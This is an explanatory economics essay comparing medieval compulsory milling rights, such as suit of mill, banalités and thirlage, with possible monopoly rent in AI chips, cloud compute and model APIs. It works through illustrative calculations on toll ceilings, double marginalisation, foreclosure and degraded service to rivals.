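# Compute and model access as a source of monopoly rent, compared with the medieval mill monopoly

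## Compulsory mills and the AI supply chain

In much of medieval Europe, a lord could oblige the people living on his land to grind their grain at his mill and give up part of it as payment. The English called this duty suit of mill, or soke in the north. The French counted it among the banalités, and the Scots called it thirlage. Lords still defended the right in court long after the Middle Ages, because captive customers made a mill more valuable. Today a few firms control most of the chips, data centres and leading models behind artificial intelligence, which raises the question of whether they can collect the same kind of income.

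Mills are a reasonable test of the idea. Bread, oatmeal and ale all began with ground grain, which spoiled easily. Winter (2026), in *Economics, politics, and custom at the country mill*, describes how householders, bakers and brewers therefore stored their grain whole and brought small amounts to the mill throughout the year. Her evidence comes from Bovey Tracey, a market town in Devon where lords and inhabitants fought over milling from 1599 to 1732. The lord claimed all the milling business for himself. Mills were also expensive. A third one at Bovey Tracey cost £100 around 1600, far more than most of its customers could have afforded.

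One large difference is that the lord's hold on his customers was a legal right, while no law obliges anybody to buy from Nvidia or OpenAI. If AI firms hold their customers, they do it through cost, know-how, contracts or being ahead of competitors. Evidence is needed to judge whether these work as well as a court decree.

### What suit of mill required

Suit of mill was a custom of the manor, an estate with its own court, and Parliament never enacted it. Braddick and Winter, in *Mill litigation in the equity side of the Exchequer c.1558 to 1815*, trace a shift in its basis. It began as something a tenant owed in return for land, but by the fourteenth century it was more often a custom binding every inhabitant of the area, whether or not they were the lord's tenants. Medievalists have disagreed about who owed it. Richard Holt thought that only unfree tenants did, while John Langdon found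 that free tenants did too. In a 1722 lawsuit, people in Bovey Tracey argued that the duty had ended when the lord sold off the last copyholds (tenancies under the custom of the manor) about twelve years before. Winter thinks the sale was irrelevant, since earlier decrees had attached the duty to living in the area.

Lords also differed in how much grain they required people to grind at their mills. At Bovey Tracey, the requirement covered everything "grown, used and spent" in people's houses. Ramsey Abbey's thirteenth-century rules, which *Bans and Monopolies* (2010) gives as typical, let anyone who had bought his corn grind it at the next mill he came to. According to the Mills Archive's *Medieval mills and milling*, John Fitzherbert made the same distinction in the 1520s between corn from the lord's ground, which went to the lord's mill, and bought corn, which its owner could take anywhere.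 This exemption cost a lord little in a village that ate what it grew, but it would cost him more once people began to buy their food.

The miller took his payment, the multure, from the customer's grain before grinding it. The multure ranged from a thirtieth to a tenth of the grain, so its money value rose with the price of corn. Customers had trouble checking how much he took. In 1602 witnesses at Bovey Tracey said that the lord had put weights and measures in the mill so that people could see whether they were getting their due, which suggests that customers did not fully trust the miller.

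In return, the lord had to keep the mill in repair, and if the grain was still unground after a set time, the customer could take it elsewhere. In England the limit was usually between 24 and 48 hours. A Court of Exchequer decree set it at 24 hours for Bovey Tracey in 1599, while Ramsey Abbey let its tenants take their grain elsewhere the same day. In eighteenth-century Brittany, a tenant might have to wait three days and nights at a watermill, or one day and night at a windmill, but only if the mill stood within 4,800 yards.

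These limits gave lords some reason to expand their mills. A lord who could keep customers waiting indefinitely had little reason to add a second pair of stones, but under the waiting rule a mill too small for its village lost business. In 1630 people in Lutterworth, Leicestershire, defended their use of other mills on this ground, telling the court that the town had grown and the customary mills could no longer serve it. In Bovey Tracey, the captive customers also maintained part of the equipment, since tenants had to repair the weir and the watercourse that fed the lord's wheels.

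### Who owned the mill and who ran it

The holder of a milling right seldom collected the toll himself. The lords of Bovey Tracey hired a miller for wages or, more often, let the mills to a tenant who paid a yearly rent and lived off the toll. The lord owed the Crown a small fixed sum of between four and five pounds a year, called the fee farm. Of the nine millers whose terms Winter could establish, five stayed for less than three years, and in the 1690s one of them described how candidates bid against each other for the tenancy at a public survey.

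Three Bovey Tracey millers told the court that they would pay a higher rent if the inhabitants reliably brought their grain. Many men could run a mill, but only one could own the right to everybody's custom, so competition among the millers passed much of the value of that right to the lord. The miller was left to deal with complaints about short measure, spoiled meal and late flour. He may have kept some of the gain by cheating. Witnesses in the 1680s accused a miller named Roger Derry of drawing off extra toll through a hole in the side of the malt mill. But most of the legal monopoly's profit went to the lord rather than the miller, whom customers dealt with. In a long supply chain, most of the monopoly profit may likewise go to a supplier behind the firm that customers deal with.

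### From the ban to thirlage

The French lord's right to a mill monopoly, the banalité, grew out of the ban, which was the authority of the Frankish kings to summon men to war, to command and to punish. Kings delegated the ban to counts, and from the tenth century castle-holders and other lesser lords took it too. They extended it to work on roads and bridges, and then to the use of mills, ovens and winepresses. By the twelfth century, the Latin word *bannum* had lost its older meaning in northern France and referred only to an economic monopoly. A lord with a banalité therefore held a public power privately, and could forbid a rival mill as well as run his own.

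The Archives de Maine-et-Loire's *Fiche moulins*, a guide to the mills of a district on the Loire, describes watermills multiplying in the eleventh century until some rivers had no room for more. The obligation to use the local mill then guaranteed each mill its customers and reduced competition. This obligation did not take hold everywhere. Mallorquí (2012) found that peasants' own mills survived on smaller streams into the fourteenth century, and suggests that lords had trouble extracting rents from people on isolated farms.

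English suit of mill rested on local memory. The lord had to show that people had ground at his mill for longer than anyone could remember, so he had to keep enforcing the duty or risk losing it. Written records helped preserve the right. When the Crown began selling its mills in 1608, the contracts transferred the suit along with the buildings. According to Braddick and Winter, the right was valuable because it could exclude competition, and buyers paid for it accordingly.

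Scots law, by contrast, treated thirlage as a servitude, a burden that stays with a piece of land whoever owns it, as a right of way does. Your Scottish Archives defines a mill's *sucken* as the lands bound to it. Electric Scotland's *The Mill and the Miller* recounts that the holders of these lands might have to pass one or even two nearer mills on the way to their own. They could also pay more than others. In *Bruce of Blairhall v. Colonel Erskine, and Other Feuars of Shirriffsmill*, a 1741 case in BAILII's online library of British and Irish judgments, the title to the mill set a toll of about a sixteenth for bound lands and a twenty-fourth for others.

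A private agreement could oblige a landholder to use a particular mill. In BAILII's *Buchanan of Glins v. Cuningham of Bandalloch*, a man who acquired land in 1657 undertook to bring all his grindable corn to the previous owner's mill. Habit counted for less than it did in England. In a 1675 case, also on BAILII, Scottish judges held that going to a mill since before living memory and paying for the grinding could not by itself bind the land. They still rejected the landholder's defence, because the mill's owner could point to more than forty years of a fixed due in barley. In a 1775 case that BAILII reproduces, a Colonel Skene argued that people bound to his mill must also dry their grain at his kiln, as they always had. The court refused him, so his control of milling did not extend to drying. The same issue arises with firms that sell both chips and software, or both cloud computing and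 models.

Compulsory milling lasted some nine centuries. Lesser lords were taking over the ban in the tenth century. According to the Mills Archive's *Early medieval mills and milling*, Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of 1086, lists more than 6,000 mills in England. By the early fourteenth century there were about 10,000. After the Black Death of the late 1340s, suits over milling dwindled in the manor courts. They revived under Elizabeth I and James I, when inflation pushed lords to raise more money from their estates, and mill cases in the Exchequer peaked in the 1630s before a long decline. France abolished the banalités in the Revolution. In Scotland the *Thirlage Act 1799* let either side convert the duty into a fixed yearly payment, and some northern English manors were still buying their release from it in the nineteenth century.

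### From chip equipment to chatbot

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts during training until the model gives useful output. Training and running a model both take vast amounts of arithmetic. The capacity to do that arithmetic is called compute, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, January 2026), by three economists at the Bank of Italy, maps the industry that supplies compute. The table follows their map, with a few buyers and sellers filled in.

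| Layer | What changes hands | Main sellers | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip equipment | Machines for making chips | ASML, Applied Materials | Chip factories |
| Memory | Fast memory that sits beside the processor | Micron, SK Hynix, Samsung | Accelerator designers |
| Chip manufacture | Chips made to a designer's plan | TSMC, Samsung | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom |
| Accelerators | Chips built for AI arithmetic | Nvidia, AMD; Broadcom, which co-designs Google's | Server makers, cloud companies |
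| Servers | Racks of accelerators with networking and cooling | Dell, Hewlett Packard, Supermicro | Data-centre owners |
| Cloud | Computing time by the hour, or under long contracts | Amazon, Microsoft, Google; also Oracle, CoreWeave | AI labs, other businesses |
| Model, through an API | Answers to requests, billed by the token | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Software firms, large companies |
| Application | A finished product, usually by subscription | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, many smaller firms | Households and offices |

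An accelerator does thousands of simple calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few at a time. Nvidia, the leading designer, is like the other designers in owning no factory for its most advanced chips, so it sends its plans to a manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan. Such a factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and its engineers need years of practice before enough of the chips work.

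Most customers at the end of the supply chain never see a chip. Their software sends requests to a model and receives the results through an API, or application programming interface. The model stays on its owner's or a cloud provider's servers. The seller charges per million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A company that sells a contract-review tool, for example, may pay a lab for every page the tool reads. The lab pays a cloud company for the machines, and the cloud company has already paid Nvidia for chips.

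The layers overlap more than a table can show. Google co-designs its accelerators, owns data centres, trains the Gemini models and sells applications built on them. Anthropic and OpenAI did not own large data centres when Carpinelli and colleagues wrote, and bought computing from cloud companies that had invested in them. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by 2023, and Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic.

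The API is the closest counterpart to the mill. The customer supplies the raw material, someone else's machine processes it and returns the result, and the charge depends on the quantity. The accelerator is more like the millstone. Millstones were the most expensive single items in medieval mill accounts, and lords on the east coast of England had them shipped from Germany. Accelerators are the most expensive item in an AI data centre. Yet suit of mill gave its privilege to the owner of the finished mill, and the quarryman had no share in it. In AI, the seller of accelerators may hold the strongest position, so the search for monopoly rent has to include suppliers, and the lord's counterpart is harder to identify than the lord was in Devon.

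Mill lords and cloud providers also have different duties to their customers. A lord who required people to use his mill had to serve them within a day or two or let them go elsewhere. Cloud customers can leave without waiting, as far as their contracts allow, but being a customer does not guarantee them capacity. Large buyers negotiate and pay for reserved capacity, among other things.

### Open-weight models

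Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, for others to download. Anyone with suitable machines can then run such a model, and often modify it, within the terms of its licence. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France have all released models this way. Users of an open-weight model need not send requests to the lab that trained it, and the lab cannot meter their use.

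A user with open weights still needs compute. In a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, the parameters alone fill 400 gigabytes of memory, many times what a good laptop has. They must sit in fast memory because the machine reads them repeatedly as it generates text. In the simplest designs, each new token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, or about 800 billion here. Newer designs use only a fraction of the parameters for each token, which reduces the arithmetic but saves little memory. Small models can run on a laptop or phone, but for large ones the user has to buy accelerators or rent them, probably from one of the cloud companies in the table. Open weights remove the lab's control over access, but not the control held by companies further up the supply chain.

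### Rent, profit and repayment

In everyday speech, rent is what a tenant pays for a house or a mill. Economic rent is narrower. It is income above what it takes to keep a resource in use and to repay the investment and risk behind it. As a sum for one year:

economic rent = revenue − running costs − wear and replacement − ordinary return on the capital

The last item is ordinary profit, the return that the owner's money could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. An owner who gets less will sooner or later stop investing. The allowance for wear and replacement repays what he has already spent, since waterwheels rot and chips go out of date. Whatever remains is economic rent, and monopoly rent is the part that comes from keeping rivals out. A lord with the best stretch of river might earn some economic rent without forcing anyone to use his mill.

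The Bovey Tracey leases show how hard it is to separate monopoly rent from the other parts of a mill's rent. In the 1590s the miller paid the lord £40 a year, or £38 when corn was cheap. By the early 1600s he paid £52. In between, the lord had spent £100 on the third mill and won the decree that obliged everyone to use his mills. If an ordinary return was 10 per cent, the new mill explains £10 of the extra £12, leaving only £2 for the decree, dearer corn and anything else. At 5 per cent, £7 remains. Repair costs would reduce either remainder, and the estimates of them that reached the court ranged from £10 to £30 a year. This calculation covers only the increase, and the original £40 may already have included monopoly rent.

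AI companies' accounts pose the same problem on a larger scale. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main hardware segments as oligopolies (markets with a few sellers) in which high barriers to entry protect high profit margins. These conditions are a good reason to look for rent, but the margins do not measure it. A chip designer's revenue also has to cover research, including research on chips that never sold, and a cloud company has to replace its accelerators after a few years.

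A low profit can also mislead, because an AI lab's largest costs are computing and the pay of a small number of sought-after researchers, and either may include economic rent that goes to someone else. The miller who paid £52 a year was in much the same position.

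## When control of a bottleneck yields rent

A bottleneck is a step in production that users cannot easily avoid and that one or a few owners control. It yields economic rent if users need what passes through it, the owner can turn them away, and they lack good alternatives. If a lord's tenants lived ten minutes from another mill and no court stopped them from using it, he could charge little more than its owner did. The developer of an open-weight model can hardly stop people from using it once they have downloaded it, so it has trouble charging them for access, even if they need the model.

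Rey and Tirole (2006), in *A Primer on Foreclosure*, call an input essential if users without access to it cannot duplicate it cheaply. Their examples include harbours, power lines and a railway bridge across the Mississippi at St Louis, which a group of railway companies owned jointly and closed to non-members. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1912 that this broke antitrust law. Other railways could have built a second bridge, and the more that would have cost, the more the owners of the first could have charged them to cross.

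### The ceiling on a toll

A customer will put up with a toll as long as going elsewhere would cost more. The most an owner can charge is therefore:

ceiling = cost of the best alternative + value of any quality difference + switching cost + (chance of detection × fine)

The quality term is positive if the owner's service is better than the alternative and negative if it is worse. The switching cost is what a customer must spend or lose to move to another supplier. The last term is the expected penalty, the average amount a customer would pay each time they broke the rule.

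Suppose a rival mill takes 5% of the grain, and carrying the grain there costs the equivalent of another 2%. If the two mills grind equally well and nothing else ties the customer to the lord's mill, the lord can take up to 7%. Suppose he then gets a court to fine people who use the rival. If he catches one offender in ten and the fine is worth 20% of the grain, the expected penalty is 2%, so he can take up to 9%.

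The lord's economic rent is less than the ceiling because he has costs. If wages, repairs and an ordinary return on the mill use up 4% of the grain, his rent is 3% without the fine and 5% with it. Only the extra 2% comes from the court, and the rest depends on the distance to the rival mill and on that mill's toll, which its owner could lower to attract more business.

At a toll just under 9%, the threat of a fine keeps everybody at the lord's mill, so the fine itself brings in no money. A court roll with few milling offences might therefore come from a manor where the duty to use the lord's mill had lapsed, or from one where people obeyed it.

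Customers also differ in how far they live from the rival mill. Suppose a fifth of the village's grain belongs to households beside it, who have no carriage to pay. Before any fine, their ceiling is 5%. If the lord charges everyone 5%, he collects 5% of the village's grain. If he charges 7% and lets those households use the rival mill, he collects 5.6%. So one would expect some leakage even when a lord is making the most of his position.

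The same calculation works for a company that uses a model through an API and could run an open-weight model instead. These numbers are invented as well:

| Part of the ceiling | Mill, as a share of the grain | API, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Best alternative | 7% (rival's toll and carriage) | $1.00 (open-weight model on rented accelerators) |
| Quality difference | none | $2.00 (less checking by staff) |
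| Switching cost | none | $0.50 (rewriting and testing software) |
| Expected penalty | 2% | none |
| **Ceiling** | **9%** | **$3.50** |

The 50 cents is the one-off $15,000 cost of rewriting software, spread over the 30 billion tokens the company expects to process. A new customer, with no software to rewrite, would pay at most $3. If a better open-weight model halves the quality difference, the ceiling for the existing customer falls to $2.50. No court fines customers for changing models, so the API seller has to rely on better quality and the cost of switching.

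The ceiling that the open-weight model puts on the API price rises with the price of computing. Suppose a rise in accelerator prices adds 50 cents to the cost of running that model. The ceiling rises to $4, but if the API seller needs as many accelerators per token, its own costs also rise by 50 cents and it gains nothing. The customer may pay the extra 50 cents, but that money goes to suppliers further up the chain.

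### When the alternative is human labour

For many companies the alternative to an AI model is to go on employing people. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, build a model of an economy that imports AI from a single foreign supplier. Firms adopt it if it lowers their costs. When the supplier charges only for use, its ceiling is:

highest usage fee = cost per unit without AI − cost of the labour still needed with AI

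If a unit of work costs $100 without AI and still needs $40 of labour with it, the AI supplier can charge up to $60. But as AI spreads, the workers it displaces have to accept lower wages elsewhere, which makes it cheaper to do the work without AI. If that cost falls to $90, the most the supplier can charge falls to $50. Mill customers did not benefit from a similar fall in the cost of their alternative.

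Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist typically charges right up to this limit, which they call the adoption frontier. It would charge less only if higher fees reduced national income, and therefore demand for AI, enough to lower its own profit. The monopolist can also charge each firm a flat fee for access. Firms will pay less for usage when the access fee is higher, so if a government caps one fee, the monopolist will raise the other.

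Usage fees raise the cost of each unit that firms produce, while access fees raise the cost of being in business, which leaves fewer firms and less variety. Both send income abroad. Displaced workers can suffer what Athey and Scott Morton call double harm. They lose wages when AI arrives, and if its price later rises, they also pay more for the things they buy. The higher price does not bring back their old jobs, because firms go on using AI at any fee below the ceiling.

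Much of this depends on the assumption that the profits leave the country. That assumption fits a country that buys all its AI from abroad, but fits the United States less well. Athey and Scott Morton say it can also represent domestic profits that reach few people.

### Several monopolists in one chain

A supply chain can have more than one bottleneck, and each owner will want a markup. *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (Linnemer, 2022) traces the analysis of this problem to the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, who wrote in 1838 about separate monopolists selling the copper and zinc for brass. A year later Charles Ellet, an American engineer, applied the idea to canals and railways. He calculated that dividing a line between two companies would raise the toll by a third.

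Economists now usually credit Spengler (1950), in *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy*, with the argument that merging two monopolists in a supply chain could lower prices. Such a merger removes double marginalisation, in which the second seller adds a markup to a price that already contains one. Spengler was objecting to American courts, which were then starting to treat a merger between a supplier and its customer as harmful in itself, much like a merger between competitors (Gabrielsen, Johansen and Shaffer, 2018).

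Suppose customers buy 100 − *p* hours of computing when the price is *p* dollars an hour, and each hour costs $20 to supply. A single monopolist does best at $60. If a chip supplier and a cloud company are separate monopolists, the chip supplier charges the cloud company $60 and the cloud company resells at $80. Linnemer's formulas extend the example to three:

| Monopolists in the chain | Final price per hour | Hours sold | Combined profit |
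|---|---|---|---|
| One | $60 | 40 | $1,600 |
| Two | $80 | 20 | $1,200 |
| Three | $90 | 10 | $700 |

Each extra monopolist makes customers worse off and reduces the owners' combined profit, because each one ignores the sales the others lose because of its markup. A merger between the two firms in the middle row would cut the price from $80 to $60 and raise their combined profit by $400.

The second markup disappears if one of the layers is competitive. With many cloud companies undercutting each other, the chip supplier could still charge $60, the cloud companies would resell the hours at $60, and the chip supplier would collect the whole $1,600. The yearly rent that millers paid at Bovey Tracey had a similar effect. The rent did not go up with each sack, and custom limited the toll, so an honest miller could not add a markup of his own.

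### Keeping rivals from the input

Foreclosure means using control of an input to deny rivals access or give them worse access. Rey and Tirole call it complete when the owner refuses to sell, or sets a price so high that it amounts to a refusal, and partial when the owner favours some firms over others. Their examples include the computer reservation systems that large American airlines built. Smaller airlines believed they paid too much to be listed, and their flights appeared in poor positions on travel agents' screens.

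Rey and Tirole argue that an owner might shut out some buyers because it may be unable to keep its own promises. In the example above, shutting out some of the cloud companies would otherwise seem to gain the chip supplier nothing, because it already collects the whole monopoly profit when they compete.

Suppose there are only two cloud companies, and the chip supplier sells each of them capacity for 20 hours at $60 an hour. Together they sell 40 hours to the public, also at $60. But once the first company has paid, the supplier can make a new deal to sell the second company 30 hours instead of 20. The public price would then drop to $50, and the joint profit of the supplier and the second company would rise from $800 to $900. The first company would lose $200, because it paid $60 each for 20 hours now worth $50. Cloud companies that foresee this will refuse to pay $60.

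The supplier can solve the problem by dealing with only one cloud company, or by buying one and refusing to supply the other. The public then pays $60 again. So a merger between a chip supplier and a cloud company would lower prices if the cloud company had been a monopolist, but might raise them if it had faced competition. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) lists both the harm and the benefit for AI, and theory has no general rule for which is larger.

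A limit on the price of the input gives an owner another motive. Rey and Tirole note that a regulated firm which cannot earn much from the bottleneck may try to profit in a neighbouring market instead, for instance by delaying or degrading rivals' connections. Custom often fixed the multure, which put mill owners in a similar position. Colonel Skene's attempt to make people pay for his kiln as well as his mill is consistent with this motive.

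Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, reports that American officials are asking whether Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, could tie developers to Nvidia's chips and software.

### Worse service at the same price

An AI provider that sells API access to application developers may also compete with them through an application of its own. It can put these rivals at a disadvantage by giving them slower responses, lower limits on text length or fewer features, without refusing their business or raising its price. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson 2026) works out when this would be profitable. The bottleneck in the title is such a provider, and inference means running a trained model to answer requests.

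The provider first sets the API price, the quality of service for its own application and the quality for rivals. Rivals see these terms and decide whether to enter. Those that enter decide how much work to put into their products. Then everyone sets prices, and consumers choose an application.

Besanson makes a few simplifying assumptions. The quality of an application is a weighted average of the service behind it and the developer's own work. Each improvement in the service costs the provider more than the last. All rivals are alike, and more of them enter when the service is good.

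Worse service for rivals has two effects on the provider's profit. Some consumers move to its own application, but some rivals give up or take their business to another provider, and their API payments stop. Besanson finds that the provider will serve itself better than its rivals if:

α × m × s₀ × [(1 − s₀) + s] > p × ρ × η ÷ q

On the left, α is how much an application's quality depends on the service, m is the provider's profit per sale of its own application, s₀ is that application's market share, and s is the share of each rival. Together they measure what the provider gains by widening the gap in quality. On the right, p is the API price, ρ is the probability that a rival enters, η is how strongly entry responds to quality, and q is the quality that rivals get. Together they measure the API revenue the provider loses by widening the gap.

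In a hypothetical case, a rival's application has 1,000 customers, and the provider earns $5 a month from each customer's API use. The provider slows the rival's service and 300 customers leave, which costs the provider $1,500 a month. If 100 of them switch to the provider's own application, where it earns $12 a month from each, it gains $1,200 and ends up $300 worse off. If 200 switch, it gains $2,400 and ends up $900 better off.

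The incentive therefore weakens when API access is already profitable, when the provider earns little on its own application, and when rivals can easily leave. Besanson notes that more companies now use software that can send requests to any of several providers, which makes leaving easier. A mill lord had this incentive only if he also sold bread or flour in competition with his customers.

Besanson extends the model to two periods to describe a strategy called "open early, closed late". In the first period, the provider treats everyone equally, and developers spend money building on its API. In the second, it lowers the quality of their service until they are only just better off staying than paying to switch. The toll ceiling applies here too, but it limits how far the provider can lower quality instead of how much it can charge.

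A provider can also reserve its best model for selected customers. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen partners, while other customers got Claude Opus 4.7. Besanson argues that the advantage lasts as long as the provider withholds the model, but that withholding a dangerous model can be good for society. Besanson treats it as a sign of a genuine safety measure that Anthropic had published its reasons, included direct competitors among the partners and promised a wider release once safeguards were ready.

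The model probably overstates the incentive for an ordinary API. It assumes each rival pays the provider a flat amount, so a rival that loses half its customers but stays in business pays as much as before. Real APIs mostly charge by the token, so the provider starts losing revenue when a rival's first customer leaves. Besanson also assumes a single provider, but acknowledges that the market for business customers had three major ones.

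Besanson also estimates the quality gap for particular companies, but these estimates are hard to accept. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the estimated gap for Google is about 0.27. The gap cannot be larger than the quality of the provider's own service, and with the values Besanson lists for Google, the formula for that quality gives at most 0.08. The conditions under which the incentive grows or fades are more useful than the ranking of firms.

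### Small inputs and lost supply

A monopolist far up the supply chain may have little effect on what the final product costs. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses a standard result to show why. For a small rise in the price of an input:

percentage rise in product cost = input's share of product cost × percentage rise in input price

If accelerators make up half the cost of running a data centre, a 10% rise in their price raises the total cost by 5%. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, is a negligible part of a finished chip's cost. If its share were a thousandth, a tenfold increase in its price would add less than 1% to the cost of the chip. Akimitsu concludes that the danger with such an input is losing it altogether, since the manufacturer cannot make the chip without gallium. China, which produces nearly all of the world's supply, began requiring licences to export gallium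 in 2023 and banned its export to the United States the next year.

Electricity is a partial exception. It is the largest single operating cost of running a model, so a higher electricity price does make models more expensive to run. But electricity is a small share of the total cost once hardware is included, and for now it is harder to connect a new data centre to the grid than to pay for its power.

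Akimitsu's result holds at today's prices, but the owner of a small input may still earn a large rent. A chipmaker that would lose $10,000 of profit on each accelerator without a dollar's worth of gallium would pay far more than a dollar for it. Because gallium is a tiny share of the chipmaker's costs, the chipmaker also has little reason to resist a price rise. Other sources of supply limit the price. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times as much gallium as the world now produces, if companies installed the equipment. That would take years, so the limit on the price is very high at first and much lower later.

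Mill users likewise faced two risks, a higher fee and an idle mill. A rise in the multure from a twenty-fourth to a sixteenth of the grain would have taken about another 2% of a household's grain, which was unwelcome but bearable. A mill that stood idle for a week would have left the household without flour. The rule that let people go elsewhere after a day or two protected them from an idle mill but not from a higher multure.

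### Do high prices just repay the investment?

The main objection is that high prices repay fixed costs and attract entrants, who then bring prices down. Korinek and Vipra describe a cost structure that fits the first part of this objection well, in which a large general-purpose model is expensive to create and cheap to run. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and such estimates usually leave out trial runs. Adapting a model to a particular task costs much less, and a lab can spread its costs across the many industries that the same model can serve.

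Suppose training a model costs a lab $1 billion, including an ordinary return to its investors. Running the model costs $1 per million tokens, and the lab sells a billion lots of a million tokens before the model goes out of date. The lab needs to charge $2 per million tokens to break even. Half its revenue is then left after running costs, but that half pays for training, so none of it is rent. If half of all such projects fail, investors will want the successful ones to charge $3, to cover the failures too. Anyone who looked only at a successful lab would see two thirds of its revenue left after running costs and might mistake the lab for a monopolist.

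Mill lords could similarly argue that nobody would build an expensive mill without guaranteed customers. But such a guarantee can continue long after the investment has been recovered. At Bovey Tracey, the increase in the lord's rent would have covered the cost of his third mill in under nine years, ignoring interest and repairs, yet his successors were still in court over the duty more than a century later. AI labs have a better case because a model goes out of date much faster than a mill, so they soon have to pay for another.

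There was also good evidence for the claim about entrants when Korinek and Vipra wrote in late 2024. Elon Musk's xAI had a model among the top three within 17 months of its founding. Sixteen labs had passed the original GPT-4, which had led the field a year before. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in under 20 months, and many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. This is close to Bertrand competition, in which firms with similar products undercut each other until the price falls to running costs.

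Prices that low earn the labs no rent and do not cover the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra compare the situation to the early years of digital platforms, when many firms accepted losses in the hope of being among the few to survive. Those that did then earned monopoly rents. Early entry into a market may therefore be a sign that investors expect rents later.

High prices do not always attract entrants either, because an entrant cares about what it will earn after it enters. If a lab takes in $4 billion a year more than its running costs and spends $3 billion a year on training, again including an ordinary return, it earns $1 billion a year of rent. A second lab would also have to spend $3 billion, and if the two shared the business equally at the same prices, each would have only $2 billion to pay for it. The second lab therefore stays out and the first keeps its rent without any legal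 ban on competitors, whereas a lord whose mill cost £100 needed a court to keep rivals out.

The number of labs a market can support depends on whether training costs or revenues grow faster. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on computing for frontier models had been tripling every year, which would leave room for fewer labs if revenues grew more slowly. They thought it unclear which would grow faster. They also saw a risk that the leading lab would use its own models to speed up its research and extend its lead. Network effects, which helped the big social platforms, seemed weaker for chatbots, since one person gets little direct benefit from another's use.

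The objection is right that high margins can accompany large fixed costs without any monopoly. But it isn't reassuring in general, because the same fixed costs can protect a rent once a lab has it. Even where such a rent exists, Athey and Scott Morton warn that limiting monopoly rents too severely could weaken the incentive to innovate if those rents are the main reward for investing in frontier AI.

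### Telling the explanations apart

Theory cannot determine how large any part of the ceiling is. A company might pay $3.50 per million tokens because the model is better, because switching is difficult, or because the lab needs to fund its next training run. If quality explains the price, the price should fall when open-weight models improve. If switching costs explain it, existing customers should stay even when new customers choose other labs. If the price only repays investment, profits across all labs, including those that fail, should average out to an ordinary return over several generations of models.

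Worse service is harder to detect than a high price. Besanson proposes sending identical requests through a provider's own application and through its API, at the same time of day, for several months. The comparison would still leave some doubt, because an application may have good reasons to add its own instructions, stored answers and tools. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that the company had moved computing power to other models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson points out that a shortage of capacity or a change in what people were asking could have looked the same from outside, and nobody had published the measurements that would settle the question.

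## How concentrated control was and is

Comparing mills with AI requires knowing roughly how many alternatives customers have. For medieval mills, this depends partly on how many people owed suit of mill, which historians disagree about.

Marc Bloch and Pierre Dockès thought that lords imposed the duty almost everywhere. Winter quotes the verdict that it was "nothing but a means of exploitation". Bloch built much of his case on lords' campaigns against hand mills. Those campaigns left far more records than villages where everyone was content with the lord's mill or where the lord never enforced his right.

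Later work on England narrowed the claim. Richard Holt thought the duty was important to milling but not essential, and that only unfree tenants owed it. If he was right, lords had to win free tenants as customers. John Langdon found that free tenants owed it too, which puts him closer to Bloch than to Holt on this point. He called the duty "pervasive", with "exceptions and complications" in where it applied and how strictly lords enforced it.

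Control also varied by lord. According to Philip Slavin's review of Adam Lucas's book on the mills of church estates (reposted in Saporiti, 2015), Lucas rejects as a myth the idea that lords universally extracted income through suit of mill. In the twelfth century many lords leased out their estates instead of running them directly, and many lost suit of mill when they did. A Benedictine house's mill income often depended on whether it had kept or regained the right. The Augustinian canons, a younger order with fewer mills, rarely had it and collected lower rents. The Cistercians earned as much from their mills as they could.

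Slavin points out that Lucas used only printed documents, and that most of his figures are snapshots of one or a few cases. The figures are good evidence that suit of mill varied between landlords, but they come from too few cases to show what share of the country's grain it covered.

### Who ground the grain

In 1994 John Ambler and Langdon estimated that manorial mills held 40% of the English milling sector south of the Humber estuary in the early fourteenth century, and a higher share in the north. The rest was divided among tenants' mills, which lords had once leased out and which had since become hereditary, borough mills owned by town corporations, and domestic milling, which people did at home on hand mills or with a horse. Banyard's *Milling through the ages* gives their rough figure for domestic milling as 20% of all grain milling. If both percentages measure the same thing, tenant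 and borough mills made up the other 40%.

Both numbers are uncertain. Winter notes that historians think the estimate of the tenants' share is too high, because tenants' mills were smaller than manorial mills and more of them did work other than grinding grain. Suppose 20% of grain was ground at home and the other 80% at equal numbers of manorial and other mills. If each manorial mill ground twice as much as each of the others, manorial mills would have ground about 53% of all grain and the others about 27%. So if the 40% comes from counting mills, it may understate the share of grain ground at manorial mills.

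The share of grain ground at lords' mills was presumably higher than the share that tenants were obliged to grind there. Not every manorial mill kept its suit, the right to require tenants to use it, so some customers could have gone elsewhere and chose not to.

Hand mills are the hardest to count because they were portable and mostly used at home, so they left few records. At Wharram Percy, a deserted village in Yorkshire, Sally Smith studied fragments of hand millstones from several parts of the site. She concluded that women did a good deal of grinding at home, although manorial lords claimed suit for two mills there. UK Flour Millers' *Milling through the ages* adds that England was importing large numbers of stones for hand mills. But a household that ground a little malt once a month could have left the same fragments as one that ground all its flour.

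Court records are biased the other way, towards large mills. Braddick and Winter matched Exchequer lawsuits between 1558 and 1815 to 1,050 mills or sets of mills, about a tenth of those in England and Wales at the start of the period. Watermills appear in 90.5% of the cases and hand mills in only 11%. Just under 60% of the cases that reached witnesses concerned suit of mill, but that figure doesn't show what share of all mills had the right. Owners who could claim it had more reason to sue, and about 95% of the cases featured a mill that paid a fee farm to the Crown, which gave its owner access to the court.

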